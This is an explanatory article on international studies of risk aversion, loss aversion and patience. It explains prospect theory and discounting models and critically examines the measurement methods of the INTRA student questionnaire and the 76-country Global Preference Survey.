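# Risk taking, loss aversion and patience across countries: the major international studies

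## What risk aversion, loss aversion and patience mean and how they are measured

Economists and psychologists use risk aversion, loss aversion and patience to describe how people choose when a payoff is uncertain or delayed. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff. A loss-averse person gives a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Patience is the willingness to give up a smaller reward now for a larger one later. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) found that patient people are more likely to save and tend to get more education, while people who readily take risks are more likely to be self-employed and to smoke.

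Most of the older evidence came from single countries or from students. Since about 2010, several research teams have put the same questions to people in dozens of countries. Two of the largest data sets are the University of Zurich's *International test of risk attitudes* (INTRA), a questionnaire for university students in 53 countries, and the Global Preference Survey (GPS), which Falk and colleagues gave to representative samples in 76 countries in 2012. *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, a recent overview by Becker, Borner and colleagues, describes pronounced differences both between and within societies. To compare how patient or cautious populations are, researchers have to turn people's choices into numbers.

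### Risk aversion and the certainty equivalent

A coin toss that pays 100 dollars on heads and nothing on tails has an average payoff of 50 dollars. If someone finds 40 dollars for sure exactly as good as the toss, then 40 dollars is that person's certainty equivalent for this gamble. A certainty equivalent below the average payoff indicates risk aversion, one equal to it indicates risk neutrality, and one above it indicates risk seeking.

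Certainty equivalents for gambles of different sizes are hard to compare, so economists often convert them into a single parameter, r. They assume the utility of an amount x is x^(1−r). With r = 0, utility is proportional to money and the person is risk neutral. With r above 0, each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. For the person in the example, 40^(1−r) must equal half of 100^(1−r). Dividing both sides by 100^(1−r) gives 0.4^(1−r) = 0.5, so 1−r = ln 0.5 / ln 0.4 = 0.76, and r is about 0.24. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, classed values from 0.15 to 0.41 as "slightly risk averse", and about a quarter of their participants fell in that range when the stakes were a few dollars.

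### Prospect theory

A single risk aversion parameter cannot describe a person who buys both lottery tickets and insurance. Buying a ticket is risk seeking because it costs more than its average payoff, while buying insurance is risk averse because the premium exceeds the average loss. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, can explain both choices using a reference point, a loss aversion coefficient and probability weighting.

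The reference point is the state from which a person counts gains and losses, usually the status quo. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) illustrated it with a 20-dollar bet on a coin toss. In the older theory, someone with wealth W decides whether to bet by comparing W with an even chance of W + 20 or W − 20. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was psychologically unrealistic, because people facing such a small bet think about winning or losing 20 dollars and hardly about their total wealth.

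Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured gains and losses from a reference point, giving a gain of x the value x^α and a loss of x the value −λx^α. An exponent α below 1 means the step from 0 to 100 dollars counts for more than the step from 1,000 to 1,100. The coefficient λ is how many times as much a loss weighs as an equal gain, so λ = 1 means no loss aversion. Among 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, they found a median α of 0.88 and a median λ of 2.25, an early estimate that many later researchers borrowed.

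Probability weighting means treating probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Tversky and Kahneman replaced the probability p with a decision weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 1 the weight equals the probability. The students' median γ for gains was 0.61, which turns a 10% chance into a weight of 0.19, a 50% chance into 0.42 and a 90% chance into 0.71. In line with these weights, their median certainty equivalent for a 5% chance of 100 dollars was 14 dollars, nearly three times the average payoff, but for a 95% chance it was only 78. The pattern reversed for losses. The typical student would pay 8 dollars to avoid a 5% chance of losing 100, but no more than 84 to avoid a 95% chance. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

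Probability weighting could also explain the 40-dollar certainty equivalent in the example. A person who values money linearly but gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.40 would name the same amount, so a single answer cannot distinguish this person from the one with r = 0.24. In *All over the map*, a study of 30 countries, l'Haridon and Vieider (2019) treated value as linear over the modest sums they offered and attributed all risk aversion for gains to probability weighting. A published r and a published weighting parameter may therefore describe the same behaviour, so it is safer to compare certainty equivalents.

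### Reading loss aversion from a mixed gamble

A mixed gamble has both a possible gain and a possible loss. Tversky and Kahneman looked for the smallest win that would make people accept an even chance of losing 100 dollars, and the median was 202, or roughly 200. A person who is just willing to accept finds the gamble as good as no gamble, which has a value of zero, so the values of the win and the loss must cancel out. If value is linear, 0.5 × 200 = 0.5 × λ × 100, and λ = 2. If value follows x^0.88, then λ = 200^0.88 / 100^0.88 = 2^0.88, or 1.84.

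Probability weights lower the figure again. In the general formula that Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, set out, λ is the value of the gain divided by the value of the loss, multiplied by the weight on winning divided by the weight on losing. Tversky and Kahneman's parameters give an even chance a weight of 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses, which brings λ down to about 1.70. One and the same answer thus yields 2, 1.84 or 1.70, depending on the model. (Their own 2.25 came from fitting all the parameters to each student's answers and taking the median, so it need not match any of these.)

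Gambles with only losses cannot identify λ, because it multiplies every outcome and cancels out of the comparison. Researchers also define λ in more than one way. Tversky and Kahneman compared a loss of one unit of money with a gain of one unit, while other theorists compare the slopes of the value curve on either side of the reference point. When researchers allow different exponents for gains and losses, the Tversky–Kahneman λ depends on the unit, so counting in cents gives a different coefficient from counting in dollars. Brown and colleagues point out that a common exponent for gains and losses removes this problem, which matters for a study in dozens of currencies.

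A harder difficulty is that people can refuse a mixed gamble without being loss averse. Someone who turns down an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100 passes up an average gain of 25, which is risk aversion by definition, whatever the reason. The reason could be diminishing utility of total wealth, but how plausible this is depends on how rich the person is. Suppose again that the person accepts an even chance of losing 100 only if the possible win is at least 200, has no loss aversion, and applies the utility x^(1−r) to total wealth. With wealth of 200 dollars, an r of 1 would explain this choice. With 1,000 dollars it takes an r of about 4.9, and with 10,000 dollars an r of about 48. For comparison, Holt and Laury's most risk-averse class, which they labelled "stay in bed", began at an r of 1.37.

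Loss aversion is therefore a much better explanation of why people with some savings refuse small bets, and l'Haridon and Vieider note that economists have come to regard it as the main one. The two explanations are hard to tell apart for people with very little, and international studies include both groups. Researchers usually address this by giving the same participants some gambles with only gains and some with only losses, estimating curvature and probability weights from those, and attributing only what remains to λ.

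### Discounting and present bias

Temporal discounting means valuing a reward less the later it arrives. In the exponential form, an amount x that arrives after t years is worth δ^t × x today. With δ = 0.9, $100 is worth $90 today if it arrives in one year and $81 if it arrives in two. The value shrinks by the same proportion with each year of delay, and a δ closer to 1 means more patience.

Many people discount a delay that starts now more heavily than an equally long delay that starts later, which is called present bias. The quasi-hyperbolic model captures this by adding a parameter, β, to the exponential formula. A reward x received today keeps its full value, while the same reward received after t periods is worth β × δ^t × x. A β below 1 reduces the value of all delayed rewards by the same proportion, and the formula is exponential if β = 1.

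Two answers are enough to estimate both β and δ. Suppose a person would give up 100 dollars now for 150 dollars in one year or 400 in ten years, but for no less. The two answers are nine years apart, so δ = (150/400)^(1/9), or about 0.90. The one-year answer then gives β = 100 / (0.90 × 150), or about 0.74. Exponential discounting fits this person badly, because it implies that someone who needs 150 dollars after one year would need 5,767 after ten. The person's preference also reverses when both payments are delayed by five years. They prefer 100 dollars today to 120 in a year, but 120 dollars in six years to 100 in five. Wang, Rieger and Hens (2016), in *How time preferences differ*, found steeper discounting of the near future in all 53 of their countries, so a single δ is seldom enough.

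People who ask for much more money to wait are not necessarily impatient. When Falk and colleagues piloted the GPS in 22 countries, some participants said that their answer would depend on inflation, or that they would always take the money now because they could not trust future prices. The team then told all respondents to assume that prices would stay the same. It is unclear how well people in a country with recent inflation can follow that instruction. Measured patience also depends on the curvature of the value function. If value follows x^0.88, the 150 dollars are worth only 1.43 times as much as the 100, so the person is a little more patient than the raw amounts suggest.

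### Four ways of asking

In the most direct format, the stated amount, participants write down the sum that makes two options equally attractive. In INTRA, students filled in the smallest X for which X dollars in one year would be as attractive as 100 dollars now. In another item, they filled in the win for a gamble with a 50% chance of losing 100 dollars. The format is fast because one answer yields one parameter, but people have to come up with a price, and that price depends on the framing. Holt and Laury note that people ask a high price when selling a gamble and offer a low one when buying, so the same person looks risk seeking as a seller and risk averse as a buyer. In the University of Zurich questionnaire, students stated the highest price they would pay for a lottery, which put them in the buyer's position.

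A price list avoids this by asking only for choices. It is a table in which one option improves row by row, and the row where a person switches reveals the preference. Holt and Laury's list had ten rows, each with the question whether the participant would rather have option A or option B. These are the rows in the middle, with the r at which A and B are equally good:

| Row | Option A (dollars) | Option B (dollars) | r |
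|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% chance of 2.00, otherwise 1.60 | 40% chance of 3.85, otherwise 0.10 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% chance of 2.00, otherwise 1.60 | 50% chance of 3.85, otherwise 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% chance of 2.00, otherwise 1.60 | 60% chance of 3.85, otherwise 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% chance of 2.00, otherwise 1.60 | 70% chance of 3.85, otherwise 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% chance of 2.00, otherwise 1.60 | 80% chance of 3.85, otherwise 0.10 | 0.97 |

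A risk-neutral person chooses A in the first four rows and B from the fifth. Someone who chooses A through row 6 and then switches to B has an r between 0.41 and 0.68. The list gives only a range for r, but it also reveals confusion. In the first round, 28 of 212 participants switched back from B to A at least once. In another common version, the gamble stays the same and a sure amount changes from row to row, so the switching point gives the certainty equivalent.

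Long lists of choices take too much time for a general survey. A staircase question reaches a similar result with a few choices, each of which depends on the previous answer. Falk and colleagues first asked respondents to choose between 160 euros for sure and an even chance of 300 euros or nothing. Those who took the sure amount next saw an offer of 80 for sure, and those who took the gamble saw an offer of 240. Someone with a certainty equivalent of 125 would see sure amounts of 160, 80, 120, 140 and 130 in turn. The five answers would place that person between 120 and 130, one of 32 possible categories. The patience question began with a choice between 100 euros today and 154 in 12 months. The delayed amount then rose to 185 for those who chose the money today and fell to 125 for those who chose to wait. However, later answers in a staircase cannot correct an early mistake. A respondent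 who chooses the gamble over 160 cannot end up with a certainty equivalent below 160.

Self-rating measures preferences without using amounts of money. GPS respondents rated from 0 to 10 how willing they were, in general, to take risks and how willing they were to give up something today to benefit more in the future. This requires no arithmetic, but the answers can't be converted into r or δ, and people in Cairo and Helsinki may mean different things by a 7.

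Researchers call a task incentivised when they pay out some of the participant's choices in real money. INTRA and the GPS used imaginary sums. Tversky and Kahneman also didn't pay by results. They paid a flat fee because, in their experience, payment by results made little difference. Holt and Laury found that it can make a large difference. With real stakes of a few dollars, 66% of choice patterns were risk-averse. When they multiplied the payoffs by 20, 56% were risk-averse if the money was imaginary and 81% if it was real. Questions about large imaginary sums therefore probably understate risk aversion. This affects the ranking of countries less than the measured levels of risk aversion, provided people everywhere understate it by about the same amount.

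### Hofstede dimensions and the between-country share

Studies that try to explain national averages often use the Hofstede dimensions, which are country scores for cultural traits such as individualism and uncertainty avoidance. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede first built them from surveys of IBM employees. Their names can mislead. According to Falk and colleagues, the uncertainty avoidance score is based on how often people feel nervous, how they judge their health, whether a manager needs precise answers to subordinates' questions, and whether employees may ever break company rules. None of the items is about a gamble. Long-term orientation sounds like patience, but it combines thrift and persistence with doing services for friends and pride in one's country. The dimensions also cannot explain differences between people in the same country, because each country has only one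 score per dimension.

In the GPS, most of the variation in risk taking and patience was among people in the same country. The between-country share is the fraction of the total variance among individuals that can be predicted from their countries' averages alone. It was 9.0% for risk taking and 13.5% for patience. Even a 9% share leaves real differences between countries, because it means that their averages typically lie about 0.3 standard deviations from the world average, and a sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate a country's average to within a few hundredths of a standard deviation. But a country's average is a much weaker guide to individuals. If two countries' averages for risk taking are 0.3 standard deviations apart and scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the country with the higher average will score higher than a random person from the other only about 59%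 of the time.

Measurement error lowers the share of variance that lies between countries, because careless answers add to the variation within a country but largely average out across a thousand respondents. If error made up 40% of the variance in individual scores, the true share for risk taking would be 15% (9 / 0.6) rather than 9%. Falk and colleagues calculate that differences between countries would outweigh those within them only if error made up more than four fifths of the variance, about twice as much as repeated tests of the same people suggest.

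## A questionnaire for students in 53 countries

Marc Oliver Rieger, Mei Wang and Thorsten Hens, finance researchers at universities in Germany and Switzerland, designed INTRA and published its results in a series of papers. The first, *Prospect theory around the world* (2011), used data from 45 countries and found substantial differences in risk aversion, loss aversion and probability weighting. The researchers later added eight more countries.

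### Sample and amounts

Nearly 7,000 students took part, an average of about 130 per country. Students are easy to reach, and most of them can handle percentages. They are also of similar age and education everywhere, so a difference between Norwegian and Nigerian students is unlikely to be due to age or schooling.

The team adjusted the amounts of money to local purchasing power and to what students in each country usually earn and spend. The local equivalent of 100 dollars should matter about as much to a student there as 100 dollars does to an American student. This conversion is necessarily rough, but most of INTRA's results are ratios, such as the price of a lottery divided by its average payoff, which are the same in any currency. Errors in the conversion matter only where preferences change with the size of the stakes, for instance if people are more patient about large sums than small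 ones. Other researchers can download the data from the University of Trier's *Neobroker data* page, but the file contains amounts the team had already standardised, so any new analysis depends on the original conversion.

### The questions

The first part of the University of Zurich questionnaire has 14 questions about money, three of which concern time. In one, students choose between 3,400 dollars this month and 3,800 dollars next month. In the other two, they state the smallest amount that would be as attractive as 100 dollars now, first for payment in one year and then for payment in ten years.

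The fourth question is about ambiguity, where the probabilities themselves are unknown. An urn contains 100 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 70 are yellow or blue in an unknown mixture. Students choose whether to bet on red or yellow, and win 100 dollars if a ball of that color is drawn. Someone with no reason to expect more blue balls than yellow ones should put the chance of yellow at 35%, so a student who bets on red gives up five percentage points for a known chance.

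Ten lotteries follow. The first six have only gains, and students write down the most they would pay to play each one. Lotteries 7 and 8 have only losses. Students imagine that they must play unless they pay beforehand, and state the most they would pay to avoid each lottery. The table shows the American amounts. For comparison, its last column gives prices predicted from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, not INTRA results, using an exponent of 0.88 and weighting parameters of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

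| Lottery | Outcomes (dollars) | Average payoff | Predicted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% chance of winning 100, otherwise 10 | 91 | 72 |
| 2 | 60% chance of winning 100 | 60 | 43 |
| 3 | 90% chance of winning 100 | 90 | 68 |
| 4 | 60% chance of winning 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,280 |
| 5 | 10% chance of winning 100 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 60% chance of winning 400 | 240 | 171 |
| 7 | 60% chance of losing 80 | −48 | 38 to avoid it |
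| 8 | 60% chance of losing 100 | −60 | 47 to avoid it |

Some of the lotteries reveal careless answers. Lottery 1 is the same as lottery 3 except that an unlucky player still gets 10 dollars, so nobody should offer less for lottery 1 than for lottery 3. Likewise, nobody should pay more to avoid losing 80 dollars than to avoid losing 100 dollars at the same odds.

Lotteries 9 and 10 are mixed gambles with even odds. The student may lose 25 dollars in one and 100 dollars in the other, and states the smallest win that would make each gamble acceptable.

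The second part of the questionnaire contains Hofstede's questions about work and values. Students rate how important they find features of an ideal job, such as job security, time for family life, or being consulted by their boss. They also say whether most people can be trusted and whether people who fail in life have themselves to blame. The team could therefore compare students' answers about gambles with the same students' values, rather than relying only on what IBM employees had said decades earlier. Some of the questions suit students poorly. One asks how often they feel nervous or tense at work, and another asks how often subordinates are afraid to disagree with their superiors, which students who have never had a full-time job can only guess. At the end, students give their age, gender, major and citizenship, and say which culture they consider themselves part of, so that analysts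 can separate foreign students from local ones.

### Cautious with gains, daring with losses

*Risk Preferences Around the World* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2015) found that in all 53 countries, students were on average risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses. A student who offers less than the average gain to play a lottery is risk averse, but one who offers less than the average loss to avoid a lottery is risk seeking. For example, a student who would pay at most 45 dollars to avoid lottery 8, which has an average loss of 60 dollars, prefers that gamble to a certain loss of 46 dollars.

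Risk aversion differed significantly between countries. Economic conditions and two of the Hofstede dimensions, individualism and uncertainty avoidance, accounted for part of the difference.

The result for all 53 countries covers too limited a range of gambles to establish a human universal. Five of the six gain lotteries offer at least a 60% chance of the large prize, and both loss lotteries have a 60% chance of a loss. At these probabilities, prospect theory predicts caution with gains and risk taking with losses, but it predicts the opposite at small probabilities. INTRA has only one lottery with a small chance of winning and none with a small chance of losing, so it can't show whether students everywhere also overpay for insurance against rare losses.

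The question format is a bigger problem. Students name a buying price in both kinds of lottery, and such prices tend to be low. A risk-neutral student who habitually names prices 30% in her own favour, as if haggling, would offer 42 dollars for lottery 2, whose average payoff is 60, and 42 dollars to avoid lottery 8, whose average loss is 60. She would look risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses, and both prices would be close to the predictions of prospect theory in the table. The same habit might lead her to ask for a possible win of 130 dollars before risking 100, which looks like loss aversion, and for extra money to wait a year, which looks like impatience.

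The questionnaire does ask for the maximum price, and many students will have answered accordingly. But the agreement across 53 countries rules out only chance as an explanation, not a bias that students everywhere share, such as a habit of bargaining. If that habit is stronger in some countries than in others, it also distorts the comparison between countries.

A low offer for lottery 4 may also reflect a student's bank balance rather than an attitude to risk. The lottery's average payoff is 6,000 dollars, and a student with 900 dollars in the bank cannot pay anything close to that. Because the money is imaginary, students could ignore their budgets, but probably only some did.

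### Estimating prospect theory from ten lotteries

In *Estimating Cumulative Prospect Theory Parameters from an International Survey* (2020), Rieger, Wang and Hens also used the lotteries to estimate the parameters of prospect theory. They concluded that the differences between countries were significant, "to some extent robust", and related to economic and cultural differences. The cautious wording seems right, because the ten lotteries contain less information about the parameters than one might expect. Probability weighting also differed between men and women.

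To see why, take a lottery that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing. If c is the highest price a student would pay and value follows a power function, then c^α = w(p) × x^α. Dividing by x^α and taking the root gives

c / x = w(p)^(1/α).

The right-hand side does not depend on the size of the prize, so a student whose value function has this form would offer the same fraction of the prize in lotteries 2, 4 and 6, which all have a 60% chance of winning. If the fraction falls as the prize rises from 100 to 10,000 dollars, either the power function is wrong or the student is taking her bank balance into account. If the fraction stays the same, the three lotteries together provide no more information about α and w than one of them.

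For example, a constant fraction of 0.43 is consistent with a linear value function and a weight of 0.43 on the 60% chance, with an exponent of 0.88 and a weight of about 0.47, or with an exponent of 0.5 and a weight of about 0.65.

Lottery 1 can help to separate these cases because its smaller prize is 10 dollars rather than nothing. Suppose a student offers 68 dollars for lottery 3. The price for lottery 1 should then be about 71 dollars if α is 1, 72 if α is 0.88 and 77 if α is 0.5. But people tend to give round prices. A student who rounds to the nearest five dollars would write 70 in both of the first two cases, so the answers would not show the difference between linear value (α = 1) and Tversky and Kahneman's estimate (α = 0.88). The estimated exponent therefore depends heavily on the assumed formula for w, which connects the weights at 10%, 60% and 90% through a single parameter.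 Another formula would give somewhat different exponents for the same prices.

The exponent and the probability weight are even harder to separate for losses. Lotteries 7 and 8 have the same probability, so under a power function they should yield the same ratio of price to loss (0.47 with the 1992 parameters), and one ratio is not enough to estimate both values. The two mixed gambles add some information. A student with equal exponents for gains and losses should ask for exactly four times as much when the possible loss is four times as large, so a departure from that factor indicates that the exponents differ. But the estimate would again depend on small departures in answers that people round.

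### Loss aversion from two questions

The INTRA team calculated each student's loss aversion score from the two mixed gambles, dividing the required win by the possible loss in each and averaging the two ratios. A student who requires a possible win of 60 dollars to risk losing 25, and 200 dollars to risk losing 100, has ratios of 2.4 and 2.0 and a score of 2.2.

The average score across countries was about 2.0, nearly the same as the 202 dollars per 100 that Tversky and Kahneman's students had asked for. Georgia had by far the highest score, 7.5. Luxembourg, Bosnia and Tanzania scored around 1, which means no loss aversion. Among regions, Eastern Europe had the highest scores and Africa the lowest. Women were more loss averse than men.

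The country values are almost certainly medians. Students could write any amount, however large, so a few answers could greatly raise a mean. If one student in a group of 100 asks for 10,000 dollars to risk 100, the group's mean ratio for that gamble rises by about 1, while the median hardly moves. Luxembourg, Bosnia and Tanzania have values near 1. If these were means, almost nobody in the three samples could have asked for a large win, which is hard to believe of such different countries.

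A median can jump when answers cluster at round numbers. If 66 of a country's 130 students ask for 200 dollars to risk 100 and the other 64 ask for 300, the median ratio is 2. If two of the 66 switch to 300, it becomes 3. Real answers are more spread out, but a few people can still move a country a long way in the ranking. This may be why Bosnia scored near 1 although its region has the highest scores.

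A ratio of 7.5 also does not necessarily mean that losses hurt Georgian students 7.5 times as much as gains please them. With an exponent of 0.88, the coefficient λ would be 5.9. Some students may also dislike gambling or disapprove of it. The form has no box for refusing a gamble at any price, so a student who wants to refuse can only leave the line blank or write a very large number. Asking two questions averages out slips of the pen, but it does little about objections to gambling or misunderstandings of the wording, because these affect both answers.

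#### Culture, religion and the weight of Georgia

In *The Impact of Culture on Loss Aversion* (2020), Wang, Rieger and Hens expected culture to affect loss aversion because emotions play a part in it, and cultures differ in how people show and control their emotions. They found higher loss aversion in countries with higher individualism, power distance and masculinity. The effect of uncertainty avoidance was less significant. Macroeconomic variables had a much weaker connection with loss aversion than culture did.

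Individualism describes societies in which people mainly look after themselves and their close family. Power distance is the extent to which people accept that power is unequal. Masculinity is a preference for achievement and competition over cooperation and care, and does not refer to the proportion of men. In the 1994 version of Hofstede's questionnaire, whose items INTRA closely follows, the masculinity score is based on questions about the importance of cooperative colleagues, the importance of promotion, trust in other people, and whether people who fail have themselves to blame. The finding that women are more loss averse than men therefore does not contradict the finding that "masculine" countries are more loss averse than others.

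The results for individualism and power distance are harder to interpret together. In Hofstede's scores, individualistic countries usually have low power distance, so if both traits increase loss aversion, their effects largely offset each other in most of the world. A statistical analysis can separate them only by relying on unusual countries such as France and Belgium, which score high on both, so the finding depends on a rather small part of the sample.

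Georgia creates a similar problem. An ordinary correlation weights countries by the square of their distance from the average. Georgia is 5.5 points above the average of 2.0, so its squared distance is about 30 times that of a country with a score of 3.0. Any trait that is strong in Georgia can therefore look like a cause of loss aversion, unless the analysis uses ranks or logarithms.

Wang and colleagues found that loss aversion was related to the distribution of the major religions and was higher where more people were Orthodox Christians. Most Georgians are Orthodox, and most other countries with large Orthodox majorities are in Eastern Europe, the region with the highest scores. These countries also share a communist past, and many went through high inflation and lost savings in the 1990s. With one score per country, INTRA cannot separate the influence of the church from that of the region's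 history.

Other studies support the survey's estimates of loss aversion better than its cultural explanation. Xie, Hwang and Pantelous (2017), in *Loss Aversion around the World*, found similar levels of loss aversion in the investments of pension funds in OECD countries, but individualism was the only Hofstede dimension positively related to them. L'Haridon and Vieider, who paid participants real money in 30 countries, found mostly weak effects of the Hofstede dimensions on risk taking.

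### Waiting a month, a year and ten years

The choice between 3,400 dollars this month and 3,800 next month offers a return of 11.8% for waiting. Compounded monthly for a year, that return would turn 100 dollars into 380. No ordinary investment pays close to that, so a student who can borrow or has some savings should wait. The team used the percentage of students in each country who chose to wait as that country's patience score.

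Someone who discounts exponentially would take the 3,400 dollars only if they would also choose 100 dollars now over 380 dollars in a year. Most people who take the earlier payment are probably not that impatient over a whole year. They may be short of money this month, doubt that the later payment will arrive, or put a special value on having the money now, so the question largely tests how people feel about the immediate future.

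The answers to the two open questions allow present bias (β) to be estimated separately from the long-term discount factor (δ). Suppose a student asks for 150 dollars after one year and 1,000 after ten, instead of 100 now. Then δ = (150 / 1,000)^(1/9), or about 0.81, and β = 100 / (0.81 × 150), or about 0.82. If β also applies to a delay of one month, this student values 3,800 dollars next month at roughly 3,070 dollars today and takes the 3,400. With the same δ and no present bias, the student would value the later payment at about 3,730 dollars and wait for it.

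Wang and colleagues found that students in every country discounted the near future more steeply, and that the annual discount rates implied by their answers varied more for short delays than for long ones. Some of this difference in variation could come from the way annual rates are calculated. Suppose students say how much they would want later instead of 100 dollars now. If one asks for 150 dollars after a year and another for 300, their annual rates are 50% and 200%. If one asks for 1,000 dollars after ten years and another for 2,000, the rates are 26% and 35%. The second answer is twice the first in both cases, but the ten-year calculation takes a tenth root, so the gap is 9 percentage points instead of 150.

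Students may also appear to discount the first year heavily because many people think in simple interest. A student who wants an extra 50 dollars for each year of waiting for 100 dollars will ask for 150 dollars after one year and 600 after ten. These answers give a δ of 0.86 and a β of 0.78, which looks like strong present bias, even though the student has treated every year alike without compounding. The same thing happens when people stop at a round number such as 1,000 because a larger one seems absurd. INTRA's long-horizon answers therefore cannot establish that present bias is universal, although they do show that students in none of the countries compound as the exponential formula requires.

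A country's δ reflects expected inflation as well as patience, while β is little affected as long as people expect inflation to be steady. The INTRA questionnaire, unlike the GPS, did not include an instruction to assume stable prices. If the student in the example expects prices to rise by 10% a year and wants to be compensated for this, the one-year answer rises from 150 to 165 dollars and the ten-year answer from 1,000 to 2,594. δ then falls to 0.74, the old value divided by 1.1, and β stays at 0.82. But a student who expects a sudden burst of inflation this year would appear present biased.

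Country medians for β and δ limit the influence of extreme answers. The percentage who waited for the 3,800 dollars has no such outliers to begin with, since each student can only tick one of two boxes. It also avoids the bargaining problem, because students do not name a price. In *Universal time preference* (2021), Rieger, Wang and Hens compared the three measures across the 53 countries:

| Pair of country measures | Correlation |
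|---|---|
| Percentage who waited and δ | 0.37 |
| Percentage who waited and β | 0.45 |
| δ and β | 0.59 |

All three correlations are positive and statistically significant, but the first two are modest for questions that the same students answered on the same page. The correlation between δ and β is more informative than it looks, because β times δ is fixed for a given one-year answer, so a higher δ means a lower β. The student in the earlier example who asked for 150 and 400 dollars had a δ of 0.90 and a β of 0.74, against 0.81 and 0.82 here. Yet δ and β rise together across countries, which suggests that students who ask for a lot after one year live in the same countries as students who ask for a great deal after ten. There is clearly some national tendency to ask for more, but it is unclear whether it reflects impatience, expected inflation, distrust of promises or a habit of bargaining.

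Culture again accounted for part of the variation in discounting. Wang and colleagues found that the Hofstede dimensions contributed significantly even after they controlled for economic conditions. Long-term orientation, however, was only weakly related to INTRA's answers. Across 51 countries, a long-term orientation score from the World Values Survey had a correlation of 0.29 with the percentage of students who waited, just above the roughly 0.27 needed for significance at the 5% level in a sample of this size. Its correlations with δ (−0.05) and β (−0.17) did not differ reliably from zero.

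### Students and their compatriots

Students are not representative of their countries' populations. According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary of the overview by Becker and colleagues, willingness to take risks typically declines with age and rises with personal income. Students are young, so they are probably more willing to take risks than the average adult. If this gap is the same size in every country, it affects the level of risk aversion that INTRA measures but not how the countries rank.

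The gap in patience between two countries' students is unlikely to match the gap between their whole populations. Patient people tend to get more education, and the share of young people who go on to higher education ranges from a small minority in some countries to a majority in others. Suppose patience follows a bell curve with the same spread in two countries, and their averages are one standard deviation apart. In the more patient country 60% of young people go to university, and in the other 10% do. If patience has a correlation of 0.3 with whatever decides who gets in, the two countries' students will differ by only about 0.67 standard deviations. This is a third less than the national difference, because students in the second country are a more select group.

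Such selection should make INTRA's differences in patience between countries too small rather than create false ones, at least if university attendance is higher in the more patient countries. The pattern remains, since across the 40 countries in both surveys, the percentage of students who waited had a correlation of 0.63 with the general population's GPS patience scores.

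## A representative survey of 76 countries

INTRA covered only students. For the GPS, Falk and colleagues wanted answers from people of all ages and levels of education, so they added their questions to the 2012 Gallup World Poll, an annual survey about social and economic issues. About 80,000 people in 76 countries took part. These countries have roughly 90% of the world's population and income.

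### Sampling

The median country sample was 1,000 people aged 15 or older. Falk and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 people each in China, India and Iran, but 504 each in Haiti and Suriname. The survey covered 25 countries in Europe, 22 in Asia and the Pacific, 15 in the Americas and 14 in Africa. The team favoured countries that do not border one another, to maximise cultural variety.

In most countries, Gallup's interviewers followed random routes and tried each household up to three times. They then selected one member at random, for example by choosing whoever had the most recent birthday. Where most people have a phone, Gallup dialled random numbers or drew numbers from phone lists. It then weighted the answers to match the population by gender, age and, where reliable figures existed, education.

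Some of the national samples leave out part of the population. In the United Arab Emirates, Gallup interviewed only citizens and Arab expatriates, who together make up less than half of adults there. In Saudi Arabia it left out non-Arabs, about a fifth of adults. It also skipped regions with about 14% of Jordan's population and 13% of Moldova's.

### Translation and amounts of money

The team had developed the questions in German. One translator produced an English, French or Spanish version, a second translated that into the local language, and a third translated the result back. If the back-translation differed from the first translator's version, the translators revised the text until they all agreed.

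The trial run in 22 countries also led to changes in wording. For example, the word "lottery" troubled some Muslim participants, so the final version uses "draw" instead. The trial involved only 10 to 15 people per country, and ten of the countries were former Soviet republics. Kenya was the only country in sub-Saharan Africa, and none was in Latin America, so the trial provides little evidence on how well people in those two regions understood the questions.

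Falk and colleagues scaled all amounts to median household income, so that each sum was the same share of a typical income in every country. The 300 euros in the German gamble became 600,000 dong in Vietnam, worth a little over 20 euros at the time. They also rounded the amounts to keep the arithmetic easy, so the stakes differed slightly between countries.

### Five choices, 32 outcomes

In one GPS staircase, respondents chose between 100 euros today and a larger sum in 12 months. The other had them choose between a sure amount and an even chance of winning 300 euros. The table shows the choices of a person who would wait a year for at least 130 euros and who values the gamble at 95 euros.

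| Choice | Offer in 12 months (euros) | Answer | Sure amount (euros) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | Waits | 160 | Sure amount |
| 2 | 125 | Takes 100 today | 80 | Gamble |
| 3 | 139 | Waits | 120 | Sure amount |
| 4 | 132 | Waits | 100 | Sure amount |
| 5 | 129 | Takes 100 today | 90 | Gamble |

The team numbered the 32 possible outcomes (2^5) from least to most patient and from least to most willing to take risks. This person gets a 23 for patience, because the required amount lies between 129 and 132 euros. A certainty equivalent between 90 and 100 euros gives a 10 for risk taking.

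The delayed amounts correspond to annual interest rates that rise in equal steps, with interest added every six months. The lowest amount, 103 euros, corresponds to 3%, the next, 106 euros, to 6%, and the highest, 215 euros, to 93%. The opening offer of 154 euros corresponds to 48%, the midpoint of the range of rates.

Anyone who refuses even 215 euros gets a 1, whether they would have accepted 220 or 2,000. This limit matters because many people want a large sum in return for waiting. In Vietnam, 676 of 1,000 respondents refused both 154 and 185 euros (in local currency), which put them in the bottom quarter of the scale. INTRA's open questions have no upper limit, but they produce extreme answers that the GPS avoids.

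The sure amounts in the risk task run from 10 to 310 euros in steps of 10. A risk-neutral person has a certainty equivalent of 150 euros and scores 15 or 16, so the upper half of the scale is for people who seek risk. Scores of 31 and 32 don't make sense as preferences, because they require choosing an even chance of 300 euros over 300 euros for sure. In Vietnam, 118 people did this. They probably misunderstood the question or chose the gamble every time without comparing the amounts, but they still received the country's highest risk-taking scores on this task.

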